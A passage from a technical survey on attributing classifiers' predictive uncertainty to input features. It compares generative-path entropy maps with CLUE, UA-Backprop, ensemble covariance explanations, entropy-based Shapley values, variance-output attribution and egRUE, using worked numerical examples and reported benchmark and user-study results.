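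Suppose the ambiguous 9 has both a gap in its loop and a bend in its stem, and either defect alone makes the digit look as much like a 4 as the two together. Let $g$ and $b$ run from 0, for no defect, to 1, for the full defect, and let the logit in favour of the 9 be

$$a = 4 - 3.8\,(g + b - gb)$$

| Loop | Stem | Logit $a$ | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Straight | 4.0 | 0.090 |
| Open | Straight | 0.2 | 0.688 |
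| Closed | Bent | 0.2 | 0.688 |
| Open | Bent | 0.2 | 0.688 |

If the path introduces both defects at the same rate, each receives half of the increase in entropy, or 0.299 nats. But closing only the loop or straightening only the stem leaves the entropy at 0.688 nats, while repairing both lowers it to 0.090.

The map also leaves out changes that would remove the doubt by making the digit a clear 4, because its reference is a 9.

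Checking two regions takes three edited images, two that each repair one region and one that repairs both. The reference image is a natural source of pixels for the repairs, as long as the joins don't create artifacts that make the classifier less certain.

A map can show which parts of an image to change to lower the classifier's uncertainty, but it doesn't show how to improve the classifier. For example, it can show that a bent stem raises the epistemic uncertainty without showing whether the training set needs more bent 9s, more bent 4s or both.

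### How accurate the generator has to be

Perez and colleagues tested the generative path on digits, clothing and faces. These images are easy to model, since each contains a single object and the faces are centred and cropped to the same size. They expect the method to work wherever a generative model can produce realistic images, such as postures, pets and landscapes, but their benchmark doesn't include any of these. They also didn't test the maps with users, so it isn't known whether the maps help people predict a classifier's behaviour or decide when to overrule it.

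According to the paper, the generator doesn't have to be particularly accurate, because the method scored well despite errors in the reconstructions. Results in the supplement give this some support. On MNIST, blurring 5% of the information removed 73.8% of the entropy when the VAE's codes had only four numbers, compared with 88.4% for the longest codes. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 35.0% and 40.5%. On both datasets, the method scored more than four-fifths as high with the shortest codes as with the longest.

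The map was less reliable for the highest-ranked pixels, as the MNIST scores at 1% showed. A reader will probably notice those pixels first, so a generator can score well enough at 5% and still produce a map that draws attention to the wrong place.

All of these VAEs also learnt from the same kind of images as the test images, and Perez and colleagues varied the code length only for the two greyscale datasets. The tests therefore support their argument when small errors are spread over an ordinary image, but don't cover a decoder that leaves out the one feature responsible for the uncertainty. How accurate the generator must be depends on the image, and it must reproduce the cause of the uncertainty more accurately than anything else.

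The following signs are worth looking for before relying on a map.

| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid colours but a total near zero | The classifier is confident, rightly or wrongly | Print $H(x)$ and use one colour scale for all maps |
| Large residual, with an object missing from the reconstruction | The decoder can't draw the cause | Copy that region from the reconstruction into the input and recompute the entropy |
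| Small residual, but the reconstruction shows a different object | The decoder has replaced something unfamiliar | Compare the two images by eye |
| Weak attributions over the whole object | Poor contrast or focus, or noisy gradients | Correct the whole image and recompute the entropy |
| Nearly blank epistemic map | The models agree, are too similar or share a bias | Train a more varied ensemble, then retrain it on half of the data |
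| Regions gain or lose large attributions after faint noise | Unstable gradients or searches | Repeat the procedure on several noisy copies |
| Large attributions in two or more regions | Each defect may be enough to cause the doubt | Repair the regions separately and together |

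## When another way of explaining uncertainty fits better

Another method may work better than the generative path for someone who has no suitable generator, needs an answer in under a second, or works with tables instead of images.

### Showing a clearer image

CLUE needs a generator too, but it leaves out the path. With $g$ as the decoder, it looks for the code that minimises

$$H\big(g(z)\big) + \lambda\,\lVert g(z) - x\rVert_1$$

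where the second term adds up the absolute changes in brightness. Antorán and colleagues chose this distance because it favours changing few pixels. The explanation is the decoded image, along with a map of what changed.

CLUE's map for images squares each pixel's change and keeps its sign. A pixel that brightens by 0.8 gets 0.64, and one that brightens by 0.1 gets 0.01, so small reconstruction errors almost disappear. The values aren't in nats and don't add up to an amount of entropy, because CLUE measures the change in entropy only for the image as a whole. For tabular data, CLUE shows how far each value moves in the ranking of the training data and highlights numerical values that move by at least 15 percentile points.

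The best evidence for CLUE is a user study. Each participant saw one example that the model was uncertain about and a similar one that it was certain about, then predicted whether the model would be certain about a new example. The four variants of the survey differed only in where the certain example came from. Ten machine-learning graduate students took each variant and answered 18 questions.

| Source of the certain example | Accuracy |
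|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| Chosen by other people from real examples | 62.2% |
| Random | 61.7% |
| One step down the uncertainty gradient (local sensitivity) | 52.8% |

CLUE led to 148 correct answers out of 180, compared with 112 for the human-chosen examples. Antorán and colleagues report extremely small p-values, but their test assumes that the answers are independent, which they concede may not be true. The difference would probably still be significant under a more careful test. Even if individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 20-point gap between two groups of ten would be about three standard errors.

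The gradient step did worse than a random example, and hardly better than guessing on questions with two possible answers. An explanation that shows an unrealistic example can therefore be worse than none. The human-chosen examples were realistic, but people could pick only from existing data, whereas CLUE could generate an example to match the uncertain one. Antorán and colleagues suggest that CLUE succeeded because of this flexibility.

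The study used two tabular datasets, one about law students with four features and one about reoffending with seven. Participants compared rows of values and never saw a pixel map. The results therefore support showing people a realistic example that the model is certain about. The generative-path method already produces such an example as its reference image, so anyone who publishes an entropy map can print that image beside it.

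Antorán and colleagues also tested whether CLUE removes real ambiguity or just exploits a weakness in the classifier. They trained a generative model on real data, treated it as the true source of the data, and used artificial data from it to train a new classifier and a new VAE. The first model gives the true class probabilities for any input, so they could use it to check whether an input changed by CLUE is really less ambiguous.

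"Getting a CLUE: A Method for Explaining Uncertainty Estimates" scored each method by how much uncertainty it removed and how little it changed the input, with 0 as the best score and 1 as the worst. For aleatoric uncertainty on MNIST, CLUE scored 0.27, a method that masks some inputs and fills them in with a generative model scored 0.50, and the gradient step scored 0.68. But on the law-student data, masking scored 0.51 and CLUE 0.64. When the data has only a few features, leaving most of them unchanged may be more useful than searching a latent space.

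A single CLUE shows one way to resolve the classifier's uncertainty and can leave out others. δ-CLUE returns several images, but many are redundant. In *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), Ley, Bhatt and Weller introduced a version that looks for a set of distinct explanations. They also introduced GLAM-CLUE, which learns one mapping for a whole group of uncertain inputs, such as uncertain 4s, and applies it to each new input in a single step. This is much faster than running a separate search for each input, but a shared mapping is likely to miss the peculiarities of an individual image, which are often what make the classifier uncertain.

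CLUE is the better choice for showing what a clearer version of the input would look like, but integrating along the generative path is worth the additional work for measuring how much each visible change affects the uncertainty.

### Passing the entropy back through the network

Wang and colleagues designed UA-Backprop to work without a generator, a search for each image or a reference image. It propagates the entropy of the input back through the network in three stages.

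In the first stage, each class $j$ receives its own term of the entropy formula, $U_j = -f_j \log f_j$. For the ambiguous digit, the 9 receives 0.329 nats and the 4 receives 0.359. In the next stage, each class passes its amount to the logits, and logit $i$ receives the fraction

$$c_{j\to i} = \frac{\exp\big((\delta_{ij} - f_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\delta_{kj} - f_k)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how widely the entropy spreads. The fractions for each class sum to one, so no entropy is lost.

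The last stage divides the uncertainty assigned to each logit among the pixels, according to how strongly they affect that logit. Wang and colleagues measure this effect with FullGrad, take absolute values and normalise the result to sum to one. Every pixel's share is therefore positive, and the shares add up to $H(x)$, with no uncertainty left over in a reference image. For an ensemble, the same procedure can explain the epistemic or the aleatoric part of the uncertainty.

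Normalisation makes the map add up to 0.688 nats even if the gradients are wrong, so this total can't be used to check the calculation the way a path integral's total can.

UA-Backprop's main attraction is speed. On the same hardware, it took 0.34 seconds for an MNIST digit and 0.46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 photograph, compared with 3.39 and 4.06 seconds for the blur path and 6.93 and 18.43 seconds for CLUE. CLUE may have been slower partly because Wang and colleagues allowed its search up to 500 steps, while the original stops after 35.

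UA-Backprop also had the highest average reduction in the blurring tests, at 0.607 across four datasets, compared with 0.581 for the blur path. FullGrad, an existing method that UA-Backprop uses as a component, scored 0.574 on its own, so it accounts for most of that performance. Results were similar on the planted squares. After the tie on CIFAR-10, UA-Backprop found the square in 75 of 200 CIFAR-100 images (37.5%) and FullGrad in 59 (29.5%), a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

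Wang and colleagues also used the maps to help train a classifier on few images. Average accuracy over the four datasets rose from 48.8% without maps to 50.7% with straight-path maps and 51.4% with UA-Backprop's maps. Their formula gives more weight to pixels with higher attributions, as long as no pixel has more than half the total. The gain therefore suggests that the maps mark informative parts of the image, which may not be the parts that cause the uncertainty.

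The temperature affects how much of the entropy is attributed to classes that the classifier has ruled out. Wang and colleagues used 0.08 for MNIST and 0.55 for the three colour datasets. With ten classes and a temperature of 0.08, all but 0.012 nats of the ambiguous digit's entropy go to the logits of the 9 and the 4. For an SVHN house number with the same probabilities, a temperature of 0.55 sends 0.505 of the 0.688 nats to the eight ruled-out classes. Almost three quarters of the map would then show which pixels affect the scores of those eight digits.

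### What a map loses without negative shares

Wang and colleagues argue that attributions should be positive because every relevant feature is imperfect and so adds to the uncertainty. Positive attributions are also useful in practice because they can't cancel, so each can be read as an ordinary percentage of the total. A region with 0.2 of 0.688 nats, for example, has 29% of the uncertainty. The straight path in the two-pixel example gave shares of 150% and −50%, which can't be read that way.

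Some features reduce uncertainty. If a digit has a smudged loop and a sharp stem, the stem may narrow the plausible classes from five digits to two. A signed map can give the smudge a positive share of the uncertainty and the stem a negative one. An all-positive map can only show the stem as faint or bright, and a bright stem looks like another source of uncertainty.

The original two-pixel classifier shows how this happens. If we take the absolute values of the pixels' effects on the logit, 6 and 2, normalise them proportionally and ignore FullGrad's additional terms, $x_1$ gets 0.520 nats and $x_2$ gets 0.173. The map doesn't show that the two pixels have opposite effects.

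A more serious problem is that the map can highlight what the two candidate digits have in common instead of what separates them. For the ambiguous 9 at the lower temperature, the map is roughly 0.320 times the relevance map for the 9 plus 0.356 times the relevance map for the 4. The stem supports both digits, so it is likely to be bright in both maps and in their sum. Yet raising both logits by the same amount does not change the balance between the two digits. The two effects cancel in the gradient of the entropy, whereas taking absolute values adds them together.

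This makes UA-Backprop a sensible tool for screening many images, or for finding a damaged region when there is no usable generator. It is less suitable for deciding which strokes to repair. Unlike the plain entropy gradient, though, it doesn't give a blank map when two classes are tied.

### Where the models in an ensemble disagree

Two features can cause uncertainty together, and a map with one number per feature has to divide their joint effect somehow. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, keep the joint effects separate. They explain the variance of the predictions in an ensemble. Each network gets an ordinary attribution map for its own prediction, and the covariance between those maps is the explanation:

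$$R_{ij} = \operatorname{Cov}_m\big(\phi_i^{(m)},\,\phi_j^{(m)}\big)$$

where $\phi_i^{(m)}$ is the attribution of feature $i$ in network $m$. An entry on the diagonal, $R_{ii}$, measures how much the networks disagree about one feature. The other entries measure whether their disagreements about two features go together. If each network's attributions add up to its prediction, the whole matrix adds up to the variance.

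Suppose one network predicts 0.9, with 0.6 attributed to the first feature and 0.3 to the second, and another predicts 0.5, with 0.4 and 0.1. The variance of the predictions is 0.04. In the covariance matrix of the attributions, each feature's diagonal entry is 0.01, and the two off-diagonal entries add the remaining 0.02. They are positive because the network with the larger attribution for one feature also has the larger attribution for the other.

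Now suppose the attributions are 0.8 and 0.1 in one network, and 0.6 and 0.3 in the other. The networks differ on both features, but the differences cancel, so both predict 0.9 and the variance is zero. The diagonal entries are still 0.01 each, and the two entries for the pair are −0.01 each.

People usually want a map for an image, but a full matrix for an MNIST digit has 614,656 entries. Keeping only the diagonal gives a map that never contains negative numbers, but its values usually don't add up to the variance. Summing each column also gives a map, splits every joint effect equally between its two features, and preserves the total.

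Bley and colleagues compared both summaries on seven tabular datasets with numerical targets. They removed features in order of importance from the 100 most uncertain test examples and measured the area under the curve of remaining variance, where a smaller area is better. They computed the attribution maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction back through the network's layers.

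| Method | Average area |
|---|---|
| Covariance of LRP maps, diagonal | 0.269 |
| Covariance of LRP maps, column sums | 0.284 |
| LRP applied to the variance itself | 0.288 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.303 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.333 |
| Plain gradient | 0.482 |

The diagonal did best on average, although the sampled Shapley values beat it on one dataset. This is surprising because the diagonal leaves out the joint effects. Bley and colleagues suggest that these effects hold only close to the original example and become unreliable as the test removes more features. A test that removes features one at a time may therefore be a poor measure of the joint effects, which distinguish this method. Schiller and colleagues used the diagonal for their maps, so their doubts about blurring tests on MNIST apply directly to it.

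A test on face photographs is more convincing because the cause of the uncertainty was known. Bley and colleagues trained five networks to classify faces as male or female, using CelebA without photographs of people in glasses. They then fine-tuned a copy of the ensemble on the excluded photographs. For the 100 test images whose uncertainty fell most after fine-tuning, the original ensemble's maps attributed much of the uncertainty to the glasses, and fine-tuning greatly reduced that share. The same happened with hats. Choosing the images with the largest fall favours clear cases, but it doesn't determine which part of the photograph the map highlights.

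Because the covariance method never generates an image, it can mark a hat or a pair of glasses that a VAE couldn't draw.

The joint effects were useful in an example about forecasting German electricity prices. Bley and colleagues found strong interactions between high renewable production and low demand around midnight during a storm in February 2020. This led them to suspect that the difference between demand and renewable production drives the uncertainty. Over the whole month, the ensemble was indeed more uncertain when that difference was low. Separate shares for production and demand wouldn't have pointed so directly to their difference.

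The method explains only disagreement between networks. If every network gives the ambiguous digit a 0.55 probability of being a 9, the variance is zero and the method has nothing to explain, although the entropy is 0.688 nats.

### Averaging over subsets of features

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players. A player's share is the average amount by which the payoff changes when that player joins a group, taken over all the orders in which the players could arrive. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, made features the players and a measure of uncertainty the payoff. In the version that Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) build on in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, the payoff for a set $S$ of features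 is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The features in $S$ keep their input values, and the others take values from background data. The expectation averages the entropy over those background values.

With the image (0, 0) as the only background example, the two-pixel classifier gives payoffs of 0.090 nats for no pixels, 0.365 for $x_1$ alone, 0.017 for $x_2$ alone and 0.693 for both. Adding $x_1$ first raises the payoff by 0.275 nats, and adding it second raises it by 0.676. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average of these, 0.476 nats, and the value for $x_2$ is 0.128. Each pixel's Shapley value is also the average of its shares from the two paths that change one pixel at a time. The straight line gave $x_2$ a share of −0.302 nats, which has the opposite sign to its Shapley value.

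With a realistic set of background examples, the values add up to $H(x)$ minus the average entropy of those examples. A feature with a positive value makes this prediction more uncertain relative to a typical one. If the average is 0.05 nats, the values for the ambiguous digit add up to 0.638 nats. If the model is uncertain about most inputs and the average is 0.5 nats, the values for an input with an entropy of 0.4 nats add up to −0.1 nats, and they explain why the model is less uncertain than usual.

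This approach needs no generator, gradients or search for a reference, and works with any model that returns probabilities. Watson and colleagues also added a statistical test of whether a feature's attributions cluster around zero, with a fixed rate of false alarms. The method suits tables, where exact calculation can be feasible. Eight features, for example, have only 256 subsets. An MNIST digit has about $10^{236}$ subsets of pixels, so users working with images must sample subsets or group the pixels into patches.

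Background values are also hard to choose. Filling in features independently can combine an age of 20 with 30 years of employment, and combining pixels from different digits produces images that no one would write. The average over subsets then includes the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, which the generative path is designed to avoid.

Koenen and colleagues extend the method to models that predict several related values, such as tomorrow's hourly temperatures. They explain the entropy of each value on its own, the entropy each value adds once the earlier ones are known, and the entropy of all the values together. The difference matters because a feature can change how the values depend on each other without making any single one more uncertain. If the correlation between two normally distributed values rises from 0 to 0.92, their joint entropy falls by 0.94 nats while their separate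 entropies stay the same.

To check this, Koenen and colleagues built an artificial model in which one of four features affected only the correlations. In the example they show, that feature's contribution was zero when they explained each value separately, but was the largest negative contribution once they accounted for the earlier values. A feature that affected only the average prediction had zero contribution throughout. The probabilities came directly from the artificial model, so the experiment confirms that the definitions work but doesn't test how well a trained network would learn each feature's role.

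### Learning the noise as a second output

When the target is a number and the uncertainty comes from noisy data, a special attribution method may be unnecessary. In *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025) give the network a second output that predicts the target's variance, then apply an existing attribution method to that output. With integrated gradients, the attributions add up to the predicted variance at the input minus that at the reference.

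The network learns the variance $\sigma^2$ by minimising

$$\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $y$ is the true value and $\mu$ is the predicted mean. If squared errors near some input average 4, this loss averages 4.00 with a predicted variance of 1, 2.39 with a variance of 4 and 3.02 with a variance of 16. The best prediction is therefore the true size of the error. Training both outputs from the start can be unstable, so the network first learns the mean alone. This also allows people to add the second output to a network they have already trained.

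Iversen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which some features determined the mean through a linear formula and others determined the strength of the noise through a formula with squares and products. A good explanation of the uncertainty should pick out the noise features and ignore the others. One score measures the proportion of noise features that the explanation recovers, and another measures the share of the total attribution that goes to the noise features.

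They compared their method with CLUE and the Shapley method of Watson and colleagues, and concluded that theirs identified the sources of noise more reliably. They also built MNIST+U, a set of digit images with known sources of uncertainty, and report that their simple approach did better than more elaborate methods in most settings.

Planted noise gives a clearer answer than blurring because the correct features don't depend on anyone's judgement. But the artificial noise followed a normal distribution, which is what the variance output assumes, so skewed or irregular noise might reduce the advantage. For CLUE, Iversen and colleagues used the absolute change in each feature as its attribution, although CLUE is designed to find a less uncertain example, not to measure contributions. Scores for individual rows may also be unreliable, because a noise feature with a value near zero may contribute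 little noise to that row, and a correct explanation could lose points for ranking it low.

In another test, they add noise to the three features rated most important to the predicted variance and check whether that variance still correlates with the model's squared errors. If the explanation has found the right features, the correlation should drop. This avoids rewarding a method simply because the uncertainty falls. A version of this test could complement blurring for entropy maps, using the classifier's mistakes instead of squared errors.

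The variance output can't measure uncertainty that comes from limited training data. The model may predict a small variance for an input unlike its training data, just as a classifier may label an unfamiliar image with high confidence.

### Unfamiliar inputs with little entropy

For such inputs, reconstruction error can itself measure uncertainty. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) attach a decoder to the inner layers of the prediction network and train it to rebuild the input. Their method, egRUE, multiplies each feature's reconstruction error by that feature's share of importance for the prediction. The products are never negative, and they add up to the uncertainty score, which isn't in nats.

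egRUE uses what the decoder can't reproduce as the explanation, whereas a generative entropy map puts it in the residual segment. At distinguishing blood-cell images from a different source from familiar ones, egRUE scored 0.997 and entropy scored 0.657, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy can still work better on familiar inputs. On a colorectal cancer dataset, its correlation with the prediction loss was 0.703, compared with 0.602 for egRUE.

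Five medical experts also tried the explanations on nine blood-cell images. Even when shown an uncertainty score, they agreed with the model in 12 of 30 responses to wrong predictions. After seeing the map, they tended to be more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones with a high uncertainty score. Results were mixed for wrong predictions with a low uncertainty score, and in four responses an expert became more confident in a wrong answer. The map always came after the score and there was no comparison group, so the experts may have changed their confidence simply because they looked at the image again. Unlike the CLUE study, this one tested image maps.

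### Choosing by need

Most of these methods explain different quantities, so their maps can disagree without any of them being wrong. Integrating along a generative path fits best when someone wants each pixel's signed contribution to the uncertainty, in nats, relative to a clear and realistic image of the same class.

| Need | Method | What its numbers add up to | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
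| Speed | UA-Backprop | Entropy of the input, with no negative shares | A suitable temperature for the dataset |
| A visible alternative image | CLUE | No amount of entropy | A generator that can reproduce the cause |
| A signed budget in nats | Generative path with residual segment | Entropy of the input minus entropy of the reference | A good generator and a reference with almost no entropy |
| Feature interactions | Covariance of explanations | Variance of the ensemble's predictions | Networks that disagree |
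| Tabular data with classes | Shapley values with entropy as the payoff | Entropy of the input minus the background average | Few features and plausible background values |
| Tabular data with a noisy numerical target | Attribution of a variance output | Predicted variance minus that of the reference (with integrated gradients) | Enough data to learn how the noise varies |
| Unfamiliar inputs with low entropy | egRUE | Weighted reconstruction error | A decoder trained on the network's inner layers |
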